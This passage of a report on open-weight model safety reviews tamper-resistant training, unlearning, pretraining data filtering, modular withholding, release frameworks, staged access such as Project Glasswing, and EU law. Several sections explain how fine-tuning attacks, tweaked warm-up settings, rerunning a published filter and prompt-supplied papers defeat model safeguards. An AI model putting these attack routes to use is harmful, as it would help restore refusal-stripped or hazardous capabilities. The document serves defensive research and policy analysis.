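- In the inner loop, a simulated attacker takes a copy of the model and fine-tunes it for 64 steps on text about the dangerous subject.
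- In the outer loop, the defender checks how much the attacked copy has learned, then adjusts the original model so that such attacks achieve less.

The outer loop runs 750 times, with simulated attacks that use different sets of text. In symbols, the defender's objective is:

minimise over θ:  λ_TR · E[L_TR(attack(θ))] + λ_retain · L_retain(θ)

Here θ is the model's weights, attack(θ) is the weights after a simulated attack, and E is the average over the different attacks. L_TR is low when the attacked copy is still bad at the dangerous subject. L_retain is low when the original model is still good at everything else. The two λs set how much each goal counts, and for biology they were 4 and 1. The method works out which change would make the attacked copy worse at the dangerous subject and applies that change directly to the original, because tracing how every original weight affects a model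 64 steps later would take too much computation.

Tamirisa and colleagues got better results from an L_TR that trained the attacked copy to be as uncertain as possible about each next word than from the more obvious choice of raising the attacker's prediction error. When they tried raising the error, the model learned to make it rise sharply for the first few steps of an attack, after which the attacker quickly recovered.

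They tested the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 on WMDP, a public set of multiple-choice questions used as a proxy for knowledge of weapons and hacking. Random guessing scores 25%. They ran 26 fine-tuning attacks against the biology version and 24 against each of the other versions, usually for 500 steps. The last column shows the result for RMU, an earlier method of removing knowledge.

| Subject | No defence | TAR before attack | TAR after attacks, average | RMU after attacks, average |
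|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 64.9% |
| Chemical security | 47.8% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 46.0% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 42.2% |

The protection lowered scores on a general knowledge test, excluding the restricted subject, by an average of 10.6 percentage points, a loss few developers would accept in a product. TAR was also much less effective at preserving refusals than at restricting knowledge. After tampering, 63.9% of attempts to get harmful answers succeeded, compared with 72.5% for a model with ordinary refusal training.

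### How small changes to the attack defeated it

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, repeated three of the attacks on the published TAR model for biology, using the original code. They ran each attack five times with different random seeds, which change chance details such as the order of the training examples. The results reported by Tamirisa and colleagues fell within the range of the new ones. But an attacker can retry after a failed attempt, and the best of the five runs for each attack scored above 60%, close to the undefended model's score.

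The attack succeeded consistently once Qi and colleagues also lengthened the warm-up, a common first phase of fine-tuning in which the size of each update gradually increases, from 30 steps to 100 and then let the updates shrink again. Both are ordinary settings. Without the longer warm-up, the model's error jumped sharply in the first few steps, and the oversized updates that followed seem to have damaged the model. TAR may therefore have worked largely by making the start of fine-tuning unstable, much like the weakness its designers had found in their first choice of L_TR.

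The test could also give misleading results. An earlier published version of the model scored about 25% on the biology questions in the standard format. Without any fine-tuning, it scored above 45% when Qi and colleagues put the same questions in Llama 3's normal chat format and read its full answers. The second version fixed this but became overly sensitive to harmless biology questions.

Averages are a poor way to report such results, because an attacker needs only one method that works. Tamirisa and colleagues had themselves found that LoRA, the low-compute fine-tuning method most people would try first, largely broke the safeguard. Qi and colleagues recommend narrower claims and compare them to the ratings on safes. A TL-15 rating means a safe withstands an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes, so a buyer can decide whether that is enough.

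Other defences have the same problem. In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) reviewed 15 methods, including TAR, and found two main kinds: those meant to stop the model from learning harmful behaviour, and those meant to make harmful fine-tuning ruin the model's general ability, leaving the attacker with a useless model. All of them are designed for a limited attack, such as a small change to the weights or a short simulated fine-tuning run, and an attacker can go beyond that limit.

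The team tested this simply by training for longer. They applied six defences to four models of seven or eight billion parameters and attacked each combination at three learning rates, for a total of 72 runs. Each run trained the model on 9,000 harmful requests and answers, repeated three times. Every defended model became more harmful than it was at release, by an average of 0.372 on a scale from 0 to 1. On Llama 3.1 at the highest learning rate, the defended models finished within 0.013 of the undefended one.

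However, one defence kept harmfulness low on one of the four models throughout, and some attacks succeeded only by damaging the model's general ability. These defences may also help prevent accidental weakening of safeguards, since a company that fine-tunes a model for customer service isn't trying to defeat them. But Zloczower and colleagues are right that nobody should yet treat these defences as lasting protection against a deliberate attacker.

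### Why unlearning often only hides knowledge

Some of these defences begin with unlearning. RMU, for example, pushes the model's internal activity on hazardous text towards a random pattern while trying to keep its activity on other text the same. The model then answers questions about the hazardous subject no better than chance, but it may still store much of what it needs to answer them correctly.

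Qi and colleagues suggest testing whether a model has really lost some knowledge by training it on unrelated material, which should not bring the knowledge back if it is gone. When they fine-tuned the TAR model on the general biology text that its designers had wanted it to remember, its score on the weapons-related questions largely recovered. Fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples also undid much of the effect of RepNoise, a related method for suppressing harmful answers.

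This also explains why Che and colleagues could restore so much "unlearned" biology with a single weight update. The update was far too small to teach the subject, but it could make knowledge still in the model accessible again. Rathi and Radford (2026) argue in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* that models are not organised so that one capability can be cleanly removed after training. A low test score after unlearning is therefore weak evidence that the weights are safe to publish, unless the developer has also tried and failed to recover the knowledge.

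### Leaving the knowledge out of training

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried the second approach. They trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on about 550 billion tokens, with and without text related to biological threats, and compared the results. Their filter had two stages:

1. A program searched every document for 6,178 technical terms, which a language model had drawn from papers on sensitive biology. Documents with fewer than two of the terms, about 92% of the main collection, went straight into the training data.
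2. A small classifier, trained on 198,184 labelled documents, read the rest and removed those that looked relevant to biological threats.

Applying both stages throughout took less than 1% of the computing power used for training. The team also tried a strict version that skipped the classifier and removed every document with two or more listed terms. A lighter version applied the same strict filter for most of training but used the classifier for the last 50 billion tokens.

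On the original WMDP biology questions, a model could score 46% just by choosing the longest answer, so the researchers removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version in which the model never saw the options together. Guessing scores about 25% on each of the tests below.

| Test | No filter | Strict filter | Lighter filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, multiple choice | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
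| Biology, options scored separately | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| General knowledge | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% |

Circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles the model's internal activity on harmful text, did slightly better than filtering on the multiple-choice version, but filtering was more resistant to attack. When O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of papers about the filtered-out subject, the filtered models resisted more than ten times as long as those with post-training safeguards. Harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia text did not raise the filtered models' biology scores, while circuit breaking quickly stopped working. By the test that Qi and colleagues proposed, the filtered models lacked the knowledge.

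The researchers also tried teaching the model false biology to make the truth harder to learn. It didn't clearly help, and it often raised scores on the biology test. They suspect that even false text made the model familiar enough with the vocabulary to guess better.

### What it costs to put the knowledge back

The longest attack in *Deep Ignorance* took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 processors. *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimates the cost at around $200. O'Brien and colleagues accept that this is not much fine-tuning, and that anyone able to run 100 steps can run thousands. They expect the main obstacle to be getting good training material. Making the WMDP data sets and tests cost more than $200,000, and a collection of truly dangerous documents might be harder to assemble.

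Keeping the removed documents private may hinder attackers less than it seems, because the researchers published their filtering code and the original text came from a public web collection. An attacker could run the same filter on that collection and keep what it rejects. Much of the rejected text would be harmless biology, but it would include the material left out of the model's training.

This suggests that undoing the filtering would cost at most roughly as much as training on everything the filter removed. The strict filter rejected 8.4% of the documents in the main collection, so training on the rejected documents would cost about 8% of the original run. The narrowest filter in the study rejected 0.94%. For a model that cost $200 million to train, 1% is $2 million, which is within the budget that OpenAI assumed for an attacker on gpt-oss. The estimate assumes that all documents are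 equally long and that a model learns as well late in training as early on. The cost is still far higher than the few dollars it takes to remove refusals, but only one group has to pay it if that group then posts the retrained model.

An attacker can also supply missing knowledge in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and put the abstract in the prompt.

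The researchers point out that someone who can find the right passage can also read it, so the model may add little. That is reasonable for a 6.9-billion-parameter model answering one question at a time, but less reassuring for current models that can search the web, compare dozens of papers and help with failed experiments. Kyle O'Brien, the study's first author, warns against relying on filtering in an online post, *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*. He worries that companies treat it as a robust solution, and expects aggressive filtering to work only for a time. A lasting safeguard would have to stop the model from learning the subject later or reasoning about it when someone supplies the text, and O'Brien thinks the science for that doesn't exist yet.

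### More precise filters

In an Anthropic experiment, *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of models from scratch, one with and one without text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Filtering had a modest effect, reducing accuracy on harmful-knowledge questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. The team describes this as a 33% reduction because filtering removed 2.9 of the unfiltered model's 8.7 points above chance. Tests of general knowledge, code and prose showed no significant loss. The researchers did not test whether fine-tuning would restore the harmful knowledge.

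Their work also showed that choosing a filter is hard. A classifier based on the large model Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best on artificial test documents but was too expensive to run on the whole collection. The team instead used it as a second check on what a smaller classifier had flagged, and the resulting model had slightly more knowledge of weapons than one trained on unfiltered data. The artificial documents were probably too unlike real web pages to predict how well the classifier would filter them.

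Rathi and Radford filtered individual tokens from training data instead of whole documents, since a mostly harmless article can contain one dangerous paragraph. They used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to preserve knowledge of biology, training models from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. For the largest model, removing whole documents worsened predictions of medical text as much as cutting the computation used in ordinary training about 30-fold. Removing tokens was equivalent to cutting it more than 7,000-fold. The effect grew with model size. Token filtering was also ten times as resistant to fine-tuning as a leading unlearning method.

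Rathi and Radford found that the filtered models learned to refuse medical questions better than the unfiltered one did. Removing a model's knowledge of a subject therefore need not make it worse at recognising requests it should refuse, and a developer could combine filtering with ordinary refusal training.

*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) goes further than filtering. Once every 50 training steps, it uses some of the removed documents to take one step in the opposite direction, making the model worse at predicting medical text. The largest model, with about one billion parameters, then needed 2.09 million tokens of medical papers to catch up with an unfiltered model, compared with 0.10 million after filtering alone. That is a 20-fold advantage, but in the smallest model it was only about threefold. The method did little harm to general ability.

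Even so, 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of what the model had trained on. The figure is hard to compare with the 305 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, because Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicts medical prose, and some of that ability probably comes from picking up the style of journal articles. On medical questions, their model scored below the filtered one throughout the longest attack. But the result makes it hard to defend any claim that filtering alone keeps a model from learning a subject through fine-tuning.

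### Parts that a developer can withhold

Filtering the training data removes sensitive knowledge for everyone, including vaccine laboratories. A developer that wanted one model with virology and one without would normally have to train twice. Several recent methods try to get both from one training run by collecting the sensitive knowledge in a separate part of the network. The developer could then delete that part before publishing the weights, and serve the complete model to vetted customers from its own machines.

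Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, call their version GRAM. They add a small module to each layer of the network for each sensitive subject. On ordinary text, the main network learns as usual. On virology text, the virology module always learns, while the main network learns only some of the time. The output of a layer is:

h_out = Σᵢ mᵢ · Eᵢ(h_in)

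Here h_in is the layer's input, E₁ is the main part and the other Eᵢ are the modules. mᵢ is 1 if part i is on and 0 if it is off. With four subjects (virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language), one training run gives 16 possible models.

Removing a module worked about as well as never training on the subject, in models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. It also resisted fine-tuning about as well as filtering the training data, and much better than unlearning. The attack used only about half a million tokens, and Roland and colleagues expect an attacker with more resources to recover part of the knowledge.

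Separate modules may also help with the sensitive documents that every filter misses. A model trained on filtered data still learns what those documents contain. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) tested a similar method and found that unlabelled sensitive documents still mostly changed the part of the network set aside for such material, apparently because that part had already begun to specialise in it.

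The largest open-weight models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which a router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks, called experts. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) adapts the idea to these models by steering hazardous material into particular experts. During later post-training, the router keeps sending related tokens to those experts, so the rest of the model can improve without learning the hazardous skill. The developer removes those experts before publishing the model. A safeguard that works on a base model is of limited use if the developer's own post-training undoes it.

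No leading developer is known to have released a model this way. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* says that the company, which worked on GRAM, has not used it in any Claude model and may never do so. A developer that released a model this way would still have to guard the withheld part, since a thief could use it to restore the public model's missing knowledge for everyone.

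### Biology, hacking and larger models

Filtering should work best where a dangerous skill depends on specific facts that appear in few documents. Much of the sensitive knowledge in biology is like this. O'Brien and colleagues contrast this knowledge with general tendencies, such as writing abuse or complying with harmful requests, which need no rare information. Models trained without toxic text can still produce it, and in some tests they were easier to trick. Casper and colleagues find that removing a whole field of science works better than removing a niche topic, presumably because a model can infer much of a niche topic from the related material that remains.

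GRAM's first experiment shows how much a model can infer about topics left out of its training data. The researchers trained small models on children's stories, leaving out certain themes. A model that had never seen a story about deadlines could predict one as well as an ordinary model 65% of the way through its training, because it had learned enough from other stories.

Hacking is closer to the story example than to virology. A model that can read unfamiliar code, spot a mistake and write a working program already has most of the skills to exploit that mistake. Removing articles about attacks from the training data would take away some known techniques, but also much of what defenders read. GRAM's cybersecurity module doesn't show whether hacking skill can be separated from general coding ability, because it was trained on research papers and tested on how well the model predicted more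 of them. Anthropic accepts that some capabilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate.

Filtering also doesn't stop a model from learning skills through practice, as GLM-5.3 learned to build attacks in post-training. A developer could leave security tasks out of that training, but nobody has shown that this would keep a strong programming model from becoming good at hacking. K3.1 Pro still matched Mythos 5 after Moonshot had reportedly weakened its hacking ability.

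Filtering training data does not always work in biology either. OpenAI filtered hazardous biosecurity material from the training data of gpt-oss, according to Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025), but Casper and colleagues describe the filter as ineffective. They can't say why, because developers rarely disclose how much they removed or how. For biological models that work with genetic sequences, the removed data may be easy to find. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) notes that the makers of the DNA model Evo 2 left out the genomes of viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants. Other researchers then improved some of its dual-use abilities by fine-tuning it on those genomes.

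It is still uncertain how these safeguards scale with model size. The 6.9-billion-parameter models in *Deep Ignorance* are about a four-hundredth the size of K3.1 Pro, and GRAM's largest was smaller still. Evo 2 has 40 billion parameters and gpt-oss 120 billion, but without unfiltered versions to compare them with, nobody can measure the effect of filtering. In the small models, filtering became more effective as size increased. However, larger models tend to learn more from each example, so they may pick up a subject from fewer documents that the filter missed, and need less fine-tuning to recover it. They are also better at using a paper that someone puts in the prompt. A developer releasing a trillion-parameter model therefore can't rely on the small-model results, and would have to attack its own filtered model to find out how much protection it has.

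## Release thresholds and staged access

Because fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals and may restore knowledge filtered out of its training data, a developer has to judge an open-weight model by what a determined person could turn it into. The developer of a closed model can take into account the controls around it, so a capability that would be unacceptable in a downloadable model can be acceptable behind an API.

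Suppose a model can carry an unskilled person through a certain attack in one attempt out of ten, 1,000 people a year try, and a country can absorb 20 successful attacks. If a closed service stops 95% of the attempts, 50 remain and about five succeed. If the same 1,000 people download the model and strip out its refusals, about 100 succeed. In general, if the closed service stops a share s of attempts:

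acceptable success rate for a download = (1 − s) × acceptable success rate behind the API

With s at 95%, the limits are 2% for the download and 40% for the API, but with s at 50%, the download's limit is half the API's. So how much stricter the rule for open models should be depends on how well closed controls work, and outsiders can seldom check that.

### The Concordia AI and Z.ai framework

Tse and colleagues published their framework for open-weight models in 2026, as a companion to a general one by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. From the general framework they take "red lines", which are unacceptable outcomes, and "yellow lines", which are early warnings that a developer should step up its precautions. They then ask developers to weigh four factors:

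- Deployment environment is the setting a model runs in, including its users, the local rules and any oversight. A closed developer can hold much of this constant. Published weights may end up in a hospital, a bank or somebody's bedroom.
- Threat source is whoever or whatever could set off the harm. The framework distinguishes ordinary users who rely on ready-made tricks, skilled developers with a single machine, professional teams, and groups with resources like a developer's own. A download reaches all of them at once.
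- Enabling capability is what the model can do towards the harm, especially at steps that would otherwise stop an attacker. For an open model, this includes whatever a well-resourced group could add by fine-tuning.
- Societal resilience is how well a society can withstand the harm and recover. Compulsory screening of DNA orders would raise it, for example, as would better defences against hacking.

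The first three factors determine how much danger a release creates, and the fourth, resilience, determines how much of it people can absorb. A model crosses the threshold when the danger exceeds that amount, so the threshold can move even if the weights stay the same. A model that is too dangerous to publish in June might be acceptable in December if companies have patched their software by then. Resilience also differs from place to place, and a download is available everywhere, so a developer that considers only well-defended countries will underestimate the risk to the others.

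The developer then places the model in one of three zones. In the green zone, the risk is broadly acceptable even if others fine-tune the model for harm, so the developer can publish the weights with ordinary documentation and some follow-up. In the yellow zone, the risk is tolerable only with further measures by the developer and the hosting platforms, so the developer should restrict or stage access, for instance by serving the model through an API while it considers publishing the weights. In the red zone, the developer suspends the release. If a model turns out to be red after its weights are published, the only remaining protection is the defences that other people have in place.

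The yellow zone is the hardest to apply to open models. In the general framework, developers manage yellow-zone risks with identity checks, filters and oversight of deployment, but they lose all three when they publish the weights. That leaves mostly safety training, which can fail after a few steps of fine-tuning. The yellow zone is therefore better treated as a reason to withhold the weights for now than as permission to publish them with safeguards.

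The framework sets no numerical thresholds. Tse and colleagues recommend a "holistic judgment" across the four factors, without a separate test for each. This avoids false precision, since nobody has a good measure of a society's resilience. But two developers could put the same model in different zones and both claim to have followed the framework. A developer that wants to publish has an obvious reason to choose green, and Z.ai is itself such a developer. Tse and colleagues cite Z.ai's two-week delay of GLM-5.3 as an example of staged release, but they don't say which zone the model was in or what result would have kept the weights private.

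### What the companies' own frameworks say

Meta has published large open-weight models for years, and its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* covers open release in more detail than most. The second version, from April 2026, defines three levels of risk. A model at the moderate level or below could not substantially contribute to any of the catastrophic scenarios Meta has identified. A high-risk model could do so once deployed. A model is at the critical level if continuing to develop it could already be dangerous, or if deploying it would make possible a catastrophe that Meta cannot prevent in the planned setting. Because this definition depends on the planned setting, the same model could in principle be high-risk as a closed product and critical if its weights were released.

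Some of Meta's tests have numerical thresholds. For example, Meta rates a model's hacking risk as moderate or lower if the model solves fewer than 75% of the simple puzzles in each category within ten attempts. Meta gives harder tests to models that do better. One sign of high risk is working code for an agent that exploits a critical flaw in popular software, and GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox might well have met that standard.

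Meta also tests a model differently depending on the planned release. For a closed product, Meta assumes attackers can only send prompts. If it might publish the weights or offer fine-tuning, it also considers attackers who train the model further, and it trains the model on the dangerous subject to find an upper limit on the model's abilities.

The instruction for a high-risk model was "Do not release" in the first version and is now "Deploy with mitigations", provided the mitigations reduce the risk to moderate or lower. This relaxes the rule for closed products but may change little for open weights, because the mitigations would have to survive further training and no known safeguard reliably does. One of Meta's example criteria for biology is that a model refuses or answers safely at least 80% of the time, and at least 40% under typical attacks. A model stripped of its refusals would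 fail both thresholds. Still, outsiders could more easily hold Meta to a plain prohibition, and Meta's own executives now decide whether the mitigations are enough.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) treats publishing an existing model's weights as a change that can make earlier assessments out of date, and calls for fine-tuning tests first. A model at the "High" level needs safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm, defined as thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The safeguards OpenAI lists against malicious users are resistance to misuse, monitoring, and limiting access to trusted users. An open release rules out monitoring and access limits, so a model at this level could hardly qualify for one.

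One possible exception is that OpenAI may lower its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model with weaker ones, provided that OpenAI says so publicly, doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and stays more protective than the rival. This could justify looser filters on a closed service. It seems a poor argument for publishing weights in response to a rival's open release, because a second open-weight model whose refusals users can remove is hardly more protective than the first.

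OpenAI (2026) confirmed in May that this framework was still the basis of its approach to severe risks. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) promised a revision, mainly to cover dangers that arise during training.

Google's Frontier Safety Framework leaves room for open release because its recommendations for securing model weights allow exceptions. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has no comparable exception for models that could help people with basic training make biological weapons. It treats theft of such a model's weights as a route to catastrophe, and publishing the weights would give everyone the access a thief would gain.

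No company's framework binds its competitors. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to open. The paper also found that Meta had released its Llama 4 models without any public assessment against its framework at the time. In the new version of the framework, Meta promises a report with each major release, whether open or closed.

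### Widening access in steps

A developer that is unsure about a model can let more people use it gradually. Thinking Machines describes a path on which each stage has its own purpose:

1. Vetted defenders use the model on the developer's servers. They look for weaknesses in their own systems and repair them before attackers have anything similar. The model is the software industry's practice of telling a manufacturer about a flaw privately before announcing it.
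2. The public gets access through a monitored service. The developer can see what people try to do with the model and which safeguards fail, while it can still change them.
3. Customers fine-tune the model on the developer's servers. This allows more misuse than prompts alone, but the developer can still watch, refuse and withdraw. Defenders benefit too: the team that won a hacking-defence contest run by the American research agency DARPA had fine-tuned a model to find and repair flaws.
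4. Anyone can download the weights.

Vetted safety researchers can also get access to the model's internals before the last stage. A developer can stop at any stage without going on to publication. Thinking Machines also warns that developers have to move through the stages fast enough for what defenders learn to stay relevant.

The early stages also suit closed models. On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra was the first model it had rated "Critical" for hacking, which ranks above High. The model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and build attacks on them without step-by-step guidance. OpenAI had already slowed the release to test the model further. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that selected organisations got the model first, with paying customers to follow within days.

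According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI gave full access to Astra's hacking abilities only to a small group that included the American government and organisations protecting critical infrastructure. It planned to admit more defenders after seeing how the first ones got on. A company can limit an ability to certain users in this way only while it runs the model. If it published the weights, it would have to remove the ability from the model, and nobody yet knows how to do that reliably for hacking.

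### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

The best-documented case of access for vetted defenders began in early April 2026. Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview could find previously unknown software flaws and write attacks on them by itself. Anthropic kept the model from the public and gave roughly 50 organisations access through Project Glasswing. Help Net Security's *Anthropic* names Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among the first partners.

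Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by 22 May the partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity in their own software, with most partners finding hundreds each. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them of high or critical severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 two versions earlier.

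Outsiders can't check the total of 10,000 yet, because publishing the details before users install the fixes would help attackers. Anthropic gives a much fuller account of its own search through more than 1,000 open-source projects. Six independent security firms did most of the checking for that search.

| Open-source flaws, to 22 May 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws of any severity | 23,019 |
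| Rated high or critical by the model | 6,202 |
| Of those, checked by people | 1,752 |
| Found to be real | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
| High or critical flaws reported to maintainers | about 530 |
| Of the reported flaws, repaired | 75 |

Of the reported flaws that were checked, 91% were real, but the model had overrated the severity of many. If the same rates held for all 6,202, nearly 3,900 would be serious flaws. One flaw the firms confirmed was in wolfSSL, a security library that billions of devices use. It would have let an attacker set up a convincing copy of a bank's website.

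Repairs lagged far behind discoveries. Only 14% of the reported flaws were known to be fixed, partly because many reports were recent and some maintainers don't announce repairs. But maintainers, many of them volunteers, were also overloaded, and some asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. A serious flaw took two weeks to repair on average.

Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced on 2 June that about 150 more organisations would join, from more than 15 countries and from fields such as power, water and health care. Each had to meet security requirements first, a sensible condition given the report that an unauthorised group had used a contractor's access to reach the model on the first day.

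Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from ordinary customers because it thought no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse. It judged the model acceptable for 50 vetted partners but not for a public API, so a closed service can also fail a release threshold. This restriction left out most defenders. Anthropic had admitted about 200 organisations by June, but it expects that hundreds of thousands will need the most advanced tools. A private company also chose who got early access, and many of its first choices were among the world's richest firms.

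### How long defenders have

The head start lasts until someone publishes the weights of a comparable model. AISI estimated in July 2026 that this takes four to seven months for hacking capabilities.

The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks. Some need only a technical background, while the hardest usually take someone with more than ten years in security. With five attempts at each task, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. The higher figure comes from the simulated company network, where GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of that kind. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older, on the short tasks, but on the network it did worse than a seven-month-old model that had not been among the leaders. An open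 model can therefore catch up on individual skills well before it can carry out a long attack.

AISI did not try to predict how soon open models would match Mythos Preview's unusually large jump in April. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of that class within six to 12 months. GLM-5.3's weights were released at the end of August, less than five months after Glasswing began, and the model built nearly as many complete attacks on ExploitBench as Mythos Preview. It was weaker than the leading models in other tests, but on this measure the window was at the short end of AISI's range.

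Four to seven months is enough to fix almost any single flaw. Under the industry's usual rule, a software maker has 90 days before the finder announces the flaw. Companies that fix their own code can move much faster. Customers of an Anthropic security product used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks.

It is not enough for everything that a model like Mythos Preview can find. Suppose Anthropic sent all 530 of its reports on serious open-source flaws in the seven weeks after the launch, or about 75 a week. At that pace, reporting all 3,900 flaws would take about a year. The actual pace was probably slower, since the scanning began before the launch, though Anthropic was looking for ways to speed it up. Maintainers would still have to write the fixes, and users to install them.

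Most defenders also have less time than the headline lag, which is measured from one model's release to another's. A water company that joined Glasswing on 2 June, for example, had only about 12 weeks before anyone could download GLM-5.3. A company that never got in had no special preparation time, though its suppliers may have fixed the software it buys. For such companies, Anthropic recommends installing updates sooner, requiring more than a password to log in, and keeping full records of network activity. A small firm could do much of that in four months without access to any advanced model.

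### When to take the next step

Thinking Machines acknowledges that its staged release process lacks clear rules for moving from one stage to the next, and plans to publish criteria and stop conditions. The evidence required for each move should depend on which protection the developer is about to give up.

| Next step | New danger | Evidence that would justify it |
|---|---|---|
| Vetted defenders | Someone steals or borrows a partner's access | Checks on each partner's security, and staff who can act on the findings |
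| Monitored public access | Users get past the safeguards | Independent testers fail to do so with realistic effort, and monitoring catches trial attacks in time |
| Hosted fine-tuning | Customers train the refusals away | The service detects known methods and tests each altered model before anyone uses it |
| Weights | Every server-side control disappears | The model is not dangerous after malicious fine-tuning, or defences are in place against what it can do |

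Success at one stage is only partial evidence that the next will be safe. If a million people use a monitored service and few of them misuse it, the monitoring may be the reason, and some criminals may be waiting until they can download the weights. Monitored access is still valuable because it can reveal kinds of misuse that nobody had thought of. But since it can't show how people will behave without monitoring, releasing the weights needs its own evidence from worst-case tests.

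For hacking, that evidence should include the state of the defences. The share of important systems running the repaired software would be a much better measure than the number of flaws found, though harder to collect, because attackers can still exploit a flaw that defenders have found but nobody has repaired. Before the first stage begins, a developer could set a target for this share and a date to review the target, so that slow repairs don't keep a useful model closed indefinitely. A fixed delay is simpler to announce and gives defenders a deadline, but it ends whether or not they have finished.

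## What the law asks of open and closed developers

A company's release thresholds bind only that company, which can usually rewrite them. Laws can bind every developer in a market, but few set separate rules for publishing weights. In the European Union and California, the main duties begin when a model's training computation passes a certain amount, whether the developer sells access to the model or publishes its weights. China mainly regulates services offered to its public, so a developer's duties there depend largely on whether it also runs the model for users. The United States has no federal statute on releasing powerful models.

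Official guidance and voluntary codes supply much of the detail. Regulators follow them in practice, but they are not law, and a court can disagree with them.

### General-purpose models in the European Union

The EU's AI Act places duties on the provider of a general-purpose AI model, which is roughly one that can do many different tasks and that others can build into products. The duties took effect on 2 August 2025. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended many other parts of the Act in July 2026 but did not change these duties.

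The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission interprets the duties it enforces. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. As a rule of thumb, the Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) and it can generate language, or generate images or video from text. Training a model with one billion parameters typically takes about that many operations, so nearly every well-known open-weight model qualifies.

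A provider's duties apply once it makes the model available in the EU, whether free or paid, for example by uploading weights to a public site or opening an API. The developer that uploads the weights is the provider, not the site that hosts them. Developers outside the EU are also covered unless they clearly exclude distribution and use in the EU. If they do, a company that builds the model into a product for the EU market becomes the provider.

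The European Commission's *Article 53* gives the current text of the basic duties and the exemption for open-source models. The exemption covers some of the paperwork and does not apply to models that pose "systemic risk", the Act's term for the dangers of the most capable models.

| Duty | Closed model | Open-source model | Open-source model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for regulators | Yes | No | Yes |
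| Information for companies building on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Policy for complying with copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of the training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Representative in the EU, for foreign developers | Yes | No | Yes |
| Risk assessment, model testing, incident reports and security | Only with systemic risk | No | Yes |

The European Commission justifies the exemption partly on the grounds that openness already provides transparency. The copyright duties remain because published weights reveal little about the training data. Below the systemic-risk level, neither open nor closed developers have to do safety testing for the Commission, so the exemption doesn't give open developers fewer safety duties than closed ones.

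Many downloadable models don't qualify for the exemption. The licence must let anyone obtain, use, change and pass on the model, and the developer must publish the weights along with information on the architecture and on how to use the model. A licence doesn't qualify if it bans commercial use or requires companies above a certain number of users to get separate permission. Meta's Llama 3 licence requires this of companies with more than 700 million monthly users. A developer also loses the exemption if it charges for commercial use or offers the model only on its own paid platform, though it can sell optional support.

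A developer can take some precautions without losing the EU's open-source exemption. It can verify the identity of people who download the model, provided that it doesn't discriminate unfairly, for instance by country of origin. It can also forbid uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, if the restriction is proportionate. Such restrictions do little to stop someone who already has the file.

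### Models with systemic risk

The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of knowing that the model will pass this level. Companies allocate computing power long before training ends, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total before the main run begins. Notification can therefore be the first legal duty a developer has for a model, months before anyone decides whether to publish the weights.

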